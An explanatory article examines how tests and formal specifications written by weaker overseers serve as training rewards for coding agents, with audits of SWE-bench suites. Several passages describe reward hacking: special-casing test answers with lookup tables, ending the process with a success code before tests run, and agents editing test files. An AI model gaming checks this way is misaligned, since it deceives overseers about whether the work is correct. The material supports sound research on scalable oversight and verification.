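# Tests and formal specifications written by weaker overseers as rewards for stronger coding agents

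## How tests and specifications become rewards

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a programming task, such as fixing a reported bug. Developers train these agents largely by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, an automatic check accepts or rejects the result, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. The check is usually a set of tests, and occasionally a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The agent's overseer is the person or model that decided what the check would count as correct.

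A weaker overseer is one that could not reliably write the code it judges, so it cannot count on knowing what a good answer looks like. Whether an overseer is weaker depends on the task, and size is a poor guide. A model with fewer parameters than the agent may still be able to solve a given task, and an experienced web developer may be the weaker party when the task is to write a graphics driver.

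### Tests, specifications and verifiers

A unit test runs a small piece of a program, typically one function, on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite is a collection of such tests. The expected results come from a test oracle, which is any source of correct outputs, such as a written requirement, a calculation by hand, or an older version of the program that people trust. A short script can produce a million inputs, but correct outputs are harder to get.

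Engineers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. But a suite with high coverage can still accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests written by language models, gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test can run every line and confirm that the output is sorted without checking whether the original list changed. If the test writer copied the expected behaviour from a program that sorts the list in place, the test will even require the violation. And a test that requires one particular order for two items with equal keys will reject a correct program if the specification doesn't require that order.

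A good test suite therefore has to pass correct programs and fail wrong ones. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) calls such suites sound and discriminative, but it defines soundness relative to one accepted solution. A stricter definition requires every correct program to pass. Much of the trouble with real test suites comes from tests that accept the one solution but reject other correct programs.

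A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a program must do, against which a proof checker can verify the code for all permitted inputs. For sorting, it might require that the output contain exactly the items of the input and that no item be smaller than the one before it. Without the requirement about containing the same items, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. A specification is weak if it admits programs its author did not intend. Unlike tests, a proof leaves no permitted input unchecked, which is why Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, reward models on a proof checker's output.

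A verifier turns a submission into a reward by running tests or checking a proof. A minimal verifier fits on half a page. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that copies the submitted code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if the test program exits without an error and 0 otherwise. All-or-nothing rewards like this are the convention, but some developers use the share of tests passed instead, an alternative that *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) examines.

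### The training loop

Training against such a check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term from *Tulu 3* (2024). That report describes an open language model whose developers replaced the usual learned model of human preferences with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. *Ockhamareto* (2026) explains a widely used variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the system samples several attempts at the same task, runs the check on each, and compares each reward with the others in the group. In simplified form, the advantage of attempt $i$ is $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average. The calculation uses no other information about the quality of the code. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75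 and each failing one −0.25. The update makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

### How a software change becomes a training task

Open-source software supplies the raw material for these rewards. On GitHub, which hosts much of it, a user files an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A developer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Careful developers include new tests in the same pull request to catch the bug if it returns.

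*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the tests in real pull requests to grade language models automatically. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran each remaining request's tests before and after applying the rest of the change. The 2,294 requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing became the benchmark's tasks.

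Training datasets have since adopted this construction. The agent receives the issue text and a snapshot of the project from before the fix, but not the tests that will grade it or the original fix, called the gold patch or reference solution. To earn the reward, the agent's patch must pass the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it. It must also pass the pass-to-pass tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so whether the agent is judged to have fixed the issue often depends on a single test.

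*Li²SAO* (2026) describes how one such pipeline scores a submission. The pipeline starts a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment), resets the project to its starting state, applies the agent's patch, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 if any fails. If the container fails to start, the pipeline excludes the attempt from training instead of counting it as a failure.

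Large developers work the same way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes mining millions of pairs of issues and pull requests, and lists 24,667 coding-agent tasks. DeepSeek accepted a task only if the gold patch repaired at least one failing test and broke no passing ones. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large model, describes extracting the same two groups of tests from real issues. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) splits each merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, and requires the check to fail with the test patch alone and pass with both.

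Passing this fail-then-pass gate is weak evidence that the tests are sound, because it runs them on only two programs, one that people accept as correct and one that they know to be broken. The tests might still reject a different correct fix or accept a plausible wrong one. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that plausible wrong fixes passed on nearly a third of the tasks that had cleared the gate. Even the failure on the old code can be uninformative. *SWE-Factory* (2025) identifies tests that fail before the fix only because a function or dependency is missing, so they never check any behaviour.

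The person who wrote these tests usually had the fix already. Liu and colleagues point out that the result tends to be a regression test, which guards against the return of one bug, rather than a specification designed to reject wrong patches. The issue was written before the fix and often omits behavior that the tests require. Even if the tests are poor, their author was not a weaker overseer, because they had just solved the same problem. Judging by developers' published training reports, most test-based rewards in use today come from people in that position, so the success of those rewards is weak evidence about overseers who have no solution to work from.

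Tasks invented by models often have the same feature. To train models on general tool use, DeepSeek had an agent write a task, a solution and a verification function together, and revise the solution or the function until the solution passed. The report gives the example of planning a trip under complicated budget rules, where finding an itinerary is hard but checking one is easy. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) addresses the case in which nobody supplies trusted test inputs or correct answers. Developers cannot compute the standard reward in that case, so they have to build a substitute.

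### A worked example: leap years

Suppose an overseer wants a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The overseer writes three tests: 2020 (yes), 2021 (no) and 2000 (yes). All three answers are right, so every correct program passes.

A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 can pass a suite of leap-year tests, even though it is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. This is a false positive, meaning wrong code that the verifier accepts. Measuring coverage would not reveal the mistake, because the program is one line long and any single test executes all of it. A test on 1900 would catch it, but randomly chosen tests often miss it. The program disagrees with the full leap-year rule on only 3 years in every 400, so a suite of 100 random years, each with the right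 answer attached, misses the mistake about 47% of the time.

Another program holds a table with three entries: 2020 yes, 2021 no, 2000 yes. It also passes, but it has nothing to return for 1900. With a default answer of "no", it would get 1900 right by luck and 2024 wrong. Special-casing means writing code that gives the expected answers on the known tests without solving the general task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a real example, a patch that recognises the seeds a test uses and returns answers from a prepared table. Held-out tests, which the agent neither sees nor earns reward on, expose the leap-year table quickly because it fails on almost any new leap year. They expose the divisible-by-4 program only if the test writer thought to include a century year such as 1900.

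A false negative is the opposite error, in which the verifier rejects correct code. An overseer who knows that century years are not leap years, but not that multiples of 400 are an exception, would write a test that rejects every program that correctly treats 2000 as a leap year. False negatives also arise when the test depends on a detail the agent could not know. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, found one in a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue reported that removing a nonexistent permission raised no error. The hidden test required the new error to include an exact sentence that appeared nowhere in the issue. The model they studied failed all eight attempts at the task, but solved it in seven of eight once they added the sentence to the task description.

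Test tampering means changing the tests, or the program that runs them, so that a submission passes. In the leap-year task, the agent might edit an expected answer or delete a failing test. With the textbook's bare verifier, it could get the full reward without editing any tests, by submitting a solution file that ends the process with a success code before any test runs. The textbook warns that this verifier is a teaching skeleton. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before its developers added defences.

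Special-casing and test tampering are both reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *The Verification Horizon* classifies reward hacking as a special kind of false positive, in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a gap. It is hard to distinguish from other false positives. For example, we can't tell from the divisible-by-4 program whether the agent didn't know the century rule or had worked out that no test would check it.

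The distinction makes no difference to training. In a group of eight attempts, suppose three follow the full rule, three check only for divisibility by 4, one stores the table of answers and one crashes. Seven pass the original three tests, so the average reward is 0.875. Each of the seven scores 0.125 above that average, and training reinforces the correct and incorrect programs equally. If the overseer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and adds a test that expects 1900 to be one, only the three divisible-by-4 programs pass. They now score 0.625 above the average, while the three correct programs score 0.375 below it. An agent that could already write correct programs is therefore trained to follow the overseer's wrong rule.

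### What an overseer has to know

An overseer can write a good test for a leap-year function without knowing that century years are leap years only when divisible by 400. For 1900, they can look up the number of days in February in an old almanac. They need correct answers for some inputs and a sense of which inputs are worth looking up, but they don't need to be able to write the function. Correct answers are harder to get when the overseer has no comparable reference, as when testing how a new database engine should behave if the power fails halfway through a write.

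Using checks as rewards raises the questions of what an overseer must know to write a check for code it could not write, and what happens when an agent is trained hard against that check, with many thousands of attempts to stumble on whatever it lets through. On the second question, the Qwen Team argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, that optimisation widens the gap between the two, and that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent improves. This is a sweeping claim based on one company's models, though the argument does not depend on anything peculiar to them.

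Overseers differ in what they know and how much they can check. A person may know what the software is for and can ask its users, but is slow and expensive, and can't read everything an agent produces. A weaker model on its own can write thousands of tests, but its only oracle is the task description and whatever it learned in training. If it can also execute code, it can observe what a program does instead of guessing. A reference solution helps far more, because the model can run it on any input and record the answer.

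Published descriptions can blur these cases. PyTester, which Liang and colleagues cite, writes tests from a task description without seeing any code, but its training rewards came from running a reference program. Calling it "code-free" would hide that reliance. The Qwen Team measured how much a correct solution helps a model with tools judge whether a task's tests match its instructions. Giving the judge the correct patch raised its recall against human labels from 79% to 87% but lowered its precision from 79% to 76%. Liu and colleagues gave their 27-billion-parameter judge the correct patch, the tests and a shell for running code. This judge was larger than the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models whose training tasks it vetted, so its verdicts cannot show what a weaker overseer would have caught.

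## Is writing a specification as hard as writing the program?

For some problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand might require trying dozens of divisors, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long can be beyond any computer available today, but checking the factors is still quick. An overseer who has never heard of a factoring algorithm could therefore reward a coding agent for writing one.

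The gap between solving and checking is smaller for sorting. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. Confirming that the result is in order takes 999,999, plus a count to make sure no item is missing. But this saves computing time, and a weaker overseer lacks skill. Someone who can write the check for a sorted list can very likely write a simple sorting program too.

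### Checking an answer without solving the problem

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) sets out a theory of program checkers. A checker takes a program and one input, and determines whether the program's output on that input is right. It may run the program on other inputs as well. The checker must accept with high probability if the program is right on every input, and reject with high probability if the output on the given input is wrong. If that output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or reject.

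A good example is deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their node names, where a checker can test an answer of "different" without solving the problem itself. Suppose a program gives that answer. The checker picks one network at random, shuffles its node names, and uses the program to test whether the shuffled network matches the first one. If the two networks are different, a correct program will always identify the one the checker picked. If they are identical, the shuffled copy looks the same whichever network it came from, so the program can only be right half the time. A wrong answer of "different" therefore has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

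This is the most encouraging theoretical result for a weaker overseer, but a checker verifies only one output at a time, so the overseer still has to choose which inputs to check. Someone also has to design the checker, which a research grant summary on Grantome describes as about as difficult as designing an algorithm for the same problem. A weaker overseer can use a checker that an expert has published, but most programming tasks don't have one.

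### When the rule is the program

Stating the leap-year rule precisely in English is nearly as hard as writing the one-line program, because both contain the same three conditions. Payroll and tax calculations are often similar, because the correct amount is whatever the rules produce and there is no simpler property to check it against.

Even then, the specification may be easier to write than a good program. Pavel Panchekha gives the Fibonacci numbers as an example of a simple specification, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A programmer can translate that almost word for word into a working program, but it takes about 40 billion function calls to compute the 50th number, while a better program needs about 50 additions. An overseer who could write only the slow program could still use it to check the fast one on small inputs.

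In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes the much broader claim that a document precise enough for an agent to reliably build working software from must turn into code or something close to it. The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI tool for coordinating coding agents, which comes with a specification that users can give to their own agent. The specification lists database fields, gives an exact formula for retry delays, and is pseudocode in places. Gonzalez gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked for a Haskell version. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

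One attempt in a less common language is thin evidence about what agents can do. The specification was also a sixth of the length of OpenAI's own implementation, which looks like a real saving of work. Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a format for configuration files that has a very detailed specification and a set of conformance tests. Most programs that read YAML still don't fully follow the specification. This is a problem for anyone hoping to generate correct programs from a specification, but it is less discouraging for an overseer who wants to grade programs, because a test suite that exposed those failures would have graded the programs correctly.

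Hillel Wayne, in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, replies that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs, and any piece of code is only one of them. Wayne imagines a customer who asks for a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres. The request leaves open whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, but it is a sufficient specification if the customer would be happy with any of these. Chad Fowler (2026), in *When Does a Specification Become a Program*, extends the argument to large systems. A team could specify everything that outsiders can observe about a service, and two programs that met that specification might still use different languages and databases and share almost no code.

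Wayne is right that a specification is distinct from a program, but writing one can still take the same knowledge as writing the other. He agrees that writing specifications remains a job for programmers, and cites Cucumber, a tool meant to let business people write formal specifications, as a failure. His idea of a sufficient specification also assumes that the implementer acts in good faith. He sets aside a converter that secretly mines cryptocurrency because nobody reasonable would build it. Training an agent against a specification reinforces whatever passes, so the overseer has to exclude programs that a specification written for a colleague could leave unmentioned.

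### Requirements that nobody has stated

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that generating a complex solution is now easier than reliably verifying it, the reverse of the classical intuition. That intuition still holds for problems like factoring. The claim is about software meant to satisfy someone, and the team points out that this person often can't say everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission.

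Fowler describes how a requirement can exist only in code. In his example, a database query contains an odd instruction about which index to use, and an agent rewriting the service might reasonably remove it. Someone had added the instruction three years earlier after discovering that the database handled certain data badly, so removing it makes the service extremely slow. The requirement was that the query finish within a certain time, but nobody had written it down.

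Specialists have the same trouble with very small programs. *On formalism in specifications* (2016) recounts how John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found seven errors in a short program that Peter Naur had proved correct. They attributed the errors partly to an inadequate specification.

Recognising a bad result is easier than predicting it. An overseer can watch the agent's programs run and add a test for each new failure. This takes less foresight than finishing the test suite before training starts, but someone has to keep watching the programs.

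### What Rice's theorem rules out

*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem (1953) as independent support for the view that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it sorts every list correctly. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

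A procedure that could always recognise correct sorting programs could also be used to determine whether any given program, Q, ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. We could build a new program that runs Q, discards the result, and then sorts its own input correctly. The new program would be a correct sorting program exactly when Q finishes.

Under the theorem, it is still possible to prove that a particular sorting program is correct, or to build a verifier that sometimes returns no answer. An overseer can require the agent to submit a proof with its code and reject every submission without a valid one. The overseer will then reject some correct programs because the agent could not find a proof, but a reliable proof checker will never accept a program that violates the specification. The theorem does not apply to tests with a time limit, because the overseer can check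 whether a program gives the right output on one input within three seconds by running it for three seconds.

Rice's theorem also applies equally to strong and weak overseers, and it does not imply that verification will get harder as agents improve. It assumes an exact specification, whereas the Qwen Team's main argument is that we lack one. That argument is good, but Rice's theorem adds very little to it.

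### What a test writer has to be able to do

To write a useful test suite, an overseer has to choose inputs likely to reveal mistakes, know the right output for each, and foresee the wrong programs an agent might plausibly submit. An overseer may have some of these abilities without the others.

An overseer can choose test inputs without being able to solve the task. If they know the input format, they can generate random cases and add obvious extremes such as an empty list. They can also compare the agent's own attempts. Suppose an overseer runs two leap-year programs on every year from 1601 to 2100, and only one of the programs includes the century rule. The programs will disagree on 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100, which gives the overseer four years to look up. Comparing attempts won't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

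Knowing the right outputs is the ability most closely tied to solving the task. A fixed set of steps that produces the right output for every permitted input is already a program, although it might be too slow to use. A test writer needs the right outputs only for chosen inputs, and can pick easy ones. For example, a person could test a program that finds the shortest delivery route by measuring the route for each of the 720 orders in which a van can visit six addresses. This method would take far too long for 600 addresses, so the tests would miss mistakes that appear only on large inputs.

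Foreseeing how a program might be wrong takes experience of how software fails. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent was fixing an option that should accept only true or false. Its patch checked whether the value was one of Python's constants True or False, and it added a test for the new behaviour. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1. A beginner could have written this patch, but writing a test that catches the mistake takes some knowledge of Python's oddities.

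Writing a test can also be easier than writing the program. A tester who has seen many calendar programs fail when the clocks change can write a good test for the next one, even if they couldn't write the program. But a stronger agent may make mistakes that the tester has never seen.

### The oracle problem

Software researchers call the difficulty of knowing the right output the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, note that researchers had worked on generating test inputs for nearly four decades but paid much less attention to checking the outputs. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described some programs as non-testable, because no oracle exists or because using one takes too much effort. The clearest case is a program that people write to find an answer they don't have. She also included cases where the tester misunderstands the task and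 is confident of the wrong answer, which is a particular danger with weaker overseers.

A partial oracle can reject some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. Barr and colleagues describe metamorphic relations, which connect the outputs of several runs of the same program. For the exponential function $f(x) = e^x$, one such relation is

$$f(a) \cdot f(-a) = 1.$$

A tester can check whether a program $f$ for computing $e^x$ satisfies $f(0.3) \cdot f(-0.3) = 1$, allowing for rounding, without knowing the value of $e^{0.3}$. Every correct program passes, but so does a program that always returns 1 or one that computes $2^x$. If the tester also requires that $f(a+b) = f(a) \cdot f(b)$ and that $f(1)$ is 2.71828..., $e^x$ is the only continuous function that passes. A tester can therefore specify a function completely without knowing how to compute it, but needs some mathematics to know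 which relations are enough.

Tests can check relations between outputs outside mathematics too. A search for pages containing either of two words should return at least as many results as a search for one of them. Fowler gives the example that decoding an encoded message should return the original message, whatever the encoding. Both checks help catch unintentional mistakes, but as rewards they are easy to satisfy without writing a working program. A search engine that never returns anything passes the first check, and an encoder that leaves every message unchanged passes the second.

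Barr and colleagues report that people usually infer these relations by inspecting the program under test, which is risky if a stronger agent wrote the program and it contains a mistake the overseer can't see. A tool called Daikon can suggest properties by running a program and recording what always holds. But these properties describe what the program does, right or wrong, so someone must decide which ones it should have. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people sorting the properties Daikon had inferred for a set of Java programs misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

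Running an older version of the software supplies answers only for behaviour that ought to stay the same, not for a new feature.

### Comparing independently written programs

Another way to test a program without knowing the correct outputs is to have someone else write a second version and compare the two programs' outputs. Barr and colleagues call the second program a pseudo-oracle. N-version programming runs several versions in parallel and takes a majority vote. Both methods require someone to write the other versions, and if a weaker overseer can't, the code has to come from the agent itself or from another capable model.

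Comparing separately written versions of a program is useful only where they make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs and checked against a reference implementation. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more versions failed together, but the actual number was 1,255.

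Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, they both fail on the same 0.01% of inputs. If instead only 2% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a random half of those, they both fail on the same 0.5% of all inputs, 50 times as many.

Coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five agent systems and 23 models, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more of these 48 to fail on the same input, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification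 that were especially hard or ambiguous. They judged the programs against their own reference implementation, checked with 82 unit tests, so the experiment did not test a weaker overseer working without a solution.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures. Comparing programs is therefore worth doing, but the overseer learns more from a disagreement than from an agreement. If only one output can be right, a disagreement means that at least one program is wrong, but programs may agree only because the agents misread the same ambiguous sentence.

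### How wrong programs survive a finite test suite

Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of inputs and the overseer runs it on 200 random inputs, with the right answer for each. The chance that it passes every test is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134,$$

or about 13%. Now suppose there are 50 such programs, each wrong on a different, unrelated 1% of inputs. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{50} \approx 0.999.$$

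This is why a test suite that is adequate for one honest attempt can fail when an agent makes many. If an engineer writes a correct program nine times in ten, and otherwise writes one that is wrong on 1% of inputs, a program that passes the 200 tests has a 98.5% chance of being correct. If an agent writes one correct program in every 50 attempts, and the other 49 are each wrong on 1% of inputs, then on average six or seven wrong programs pass along with the correct one. Only about 13% of the agent's programs that earn the reward are correct, even though the tests and their answers are the same.

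More random tests can fix this particular problem, and it takes surprisingly few. About 850 tests would reduce to 1% the chance that any of the 50 wrong programs passes them all, and about 1,830 would do the same for a million wrong programs. But the overseer needs the right answer for each test, and working those out is slow without a reference solution.

Rarer mistakes are much harder to catch. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, individual programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million. A program with that failure rate has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests. To be 95% confident that a program fails on fewer than one input in a billion, a tester would need about three billion random tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the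 reliability that life-critical software needs.

The calculation for 50 programs assumes that their errors are independent, and Knight and Leveson's result gives a reason to doubt it. If all 50 programs fail on exactly the same inputs, they pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one survives drops from 99.9% back to 13%. But when the shared mistake does survive, all 50 programs pass, so comparing them reveals nothing and the overseer has no failing attempt to learn from.

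The tests may not be independent either. People test the cases they think of rather than a random sample of what users might do, so 200 tests may cover the same handful of behaviours many times over. Adding more tests of the same kind will not expose a mistake in a case nobody thought of, such as the century years.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent's programs don't depend on which tests the overseer chose. That assumption fails if the agent can read the tests, or if it trains on the same ones often enough to learn to fit its code to them. By the formula, a program that is wrong on 99% of inputs has a one in $10^{400}$ chance of passing 200 random tests, but it will pass every time if it stores the 200 expected answers. Drawing fresh tests for each attempt would restore the original odds, but the overseer would then need an unlimited supply of correct answers.

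## Audits of existing test suites

The tests in SWE-bench are about as good as test-based rewards usually get, since most were written by people who had just written the fix. If these tests still accept wrong code or reject correct code, an overseer who could not have written the fix will probably write worse tests.

Most auditors have examined SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three per task, and OpenAI dropped those with serious problems. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, reports that 93 reviewers took part and flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests. It also notes that the review checked only whether tests reject valid fixes, not whether they accept wrong ones.

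### Wrong code that passes

The problem of incorrect code passing tests is older than language models. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review more than a decade of work on systems that generate many candidate fixes for a bug and keep one that passes the tests. When Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from such systems, they found some that passed while breaking the program's functionality. In one setup, the patched program was part of the system that judged the tests. Long and Rinard later found that, in two repair systems, incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

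An early audit of code written by language models used HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short programming tasks. Each task has 7.7 tests on average, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that creates more test inputs by using a language model and by altering existing inputs. EvalPlus multiplied the number of tests by about 80, and models' pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). A reduced version with 47 times fewer tests worked about as well, so most of the added tests were redundant. The original suites lacked a small number of inputs that their writers hadn't thought of. HumanEval includes a working implementation of every function, which can supply the right output for any new input.

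*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are wrong. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. At least one previously passing patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

A language model, GPT-5 by default, wrote the new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the original tests. Its first tests caught a wrong patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines that no test had yet executed raised this only to 198, which is more evidence that coverage is a poor guide. The gain was larger when the model wrote faulty variants of the gold patch that still passed the tests, then wrote a test to reject each one.

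One Django task required a change in how the framework passes a database password to another program. The original test used only a text password. The new test rejects 25 patches that don't convert other values, such as numbers, to text. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention other kinds of password. The requirement comes from the gold patch, so someone could reasonably object that the agent wasn't told about it.

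When the team inspected the results, it found the same fault in some of its own tests. The new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required patches to match details of the gold patch, and the team had to correct them. Excluding those tasks gives a more cautious count of 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the 11,041.

An earlier tool, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1%. The patches and the original suites were identical, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the auditors' tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that new tests overturned an even higher share, 26.8%, of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. Its auditor accepted any test that failed on the agent's patch and passed on the gold patch, so some of the overturned patches may be correct but differ from the original fix in ways the issue leaves open.

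In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write wrong patches that would still pass, instead of collecting agents' patches, and ran each one against the project's own tests. In later rounds, the model could use the logs of its failed attempts. Wrong patches passed the tests for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (29%), nine of them in the first round. The model's usage cost about six dollars. Rajan also tried R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, with one attempt per task. Of 20 sampled tasks, 16 gave a usable result, and the wrong patch passed in four of those (25%).

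Running the tests shows that a patch passes, but the evidence that the patch is wrong is weaker, since it rests mainly on the model having followed the instruction to write a wrong one. The audit also has only one author, and its 49 tasks come from just two of the benchmark's 12 projects. It flagged 14 tasks, eight from Django and six from Astropy, an astronomy library. That rate is close to the one in Arctic-SWE, where Liu and colleagues found nearly a third of test suites too loose. It is well below the 77% of Verified tasks that *RoboBugBench* cites from another audit, but the share of tasks with a known wrong patch can only rise as people search harder.

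To see whether loose tests affect real agents, Rajan compared the pass rates of 134 public submissions on the 14 flagged tasks and on the other 35. Among tasks that human reviewers had rated equally difficult, the pass rate was 14.14 percentage points higher on the flagged ones (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

That interval is much too narrow for a claim about tasks in general. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so if the flagged ones happened to be easier in a way the difficulty ratings missed, nearly every submission would do better on them. For a single submission that passes 60% of tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

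$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{14} + \tfrac{1}{35}\right)} \approx 0.155,$$

or about 15 points. Averaging over 134 submissions removes the part of this error that comes from each agent's luck. It can't remove the part that comes from which tasks landed in which group.

### Correct code that fails

The best-known figure for the opposite error comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

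Tests that reject correct code make agents fail, so a sample of tasks that o3 often failed was bound to contain many such tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Rajan quotes the 59.4% as a share of "failed tasks" and lists it as support for the finding that test suites accept wrong code, but it mostly measures the share of tasks whose tests reject correct code.

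In one of OpenAI's examples, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function whose name does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another, from the algebra library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the task description covers only one.

An agent can pass tests like these if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not. Rewarding agents for passing such a test favours those that have seen the project's history over those that can fix the bug.

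OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later after auditing it too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

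This 30% includes both kinds of error. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Subtracting those leaves just under a quarter of the tasks, where the tests are too strict or the description omits or contradicts what they require. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so it must have passed some of these tasks too, by guessing or remembering what the maintainers chose.

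Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests across both benchmarks instead of starting from failures. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged as overspecified only if both concluded that its tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. This flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). On average, the 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the other Verified tasks.

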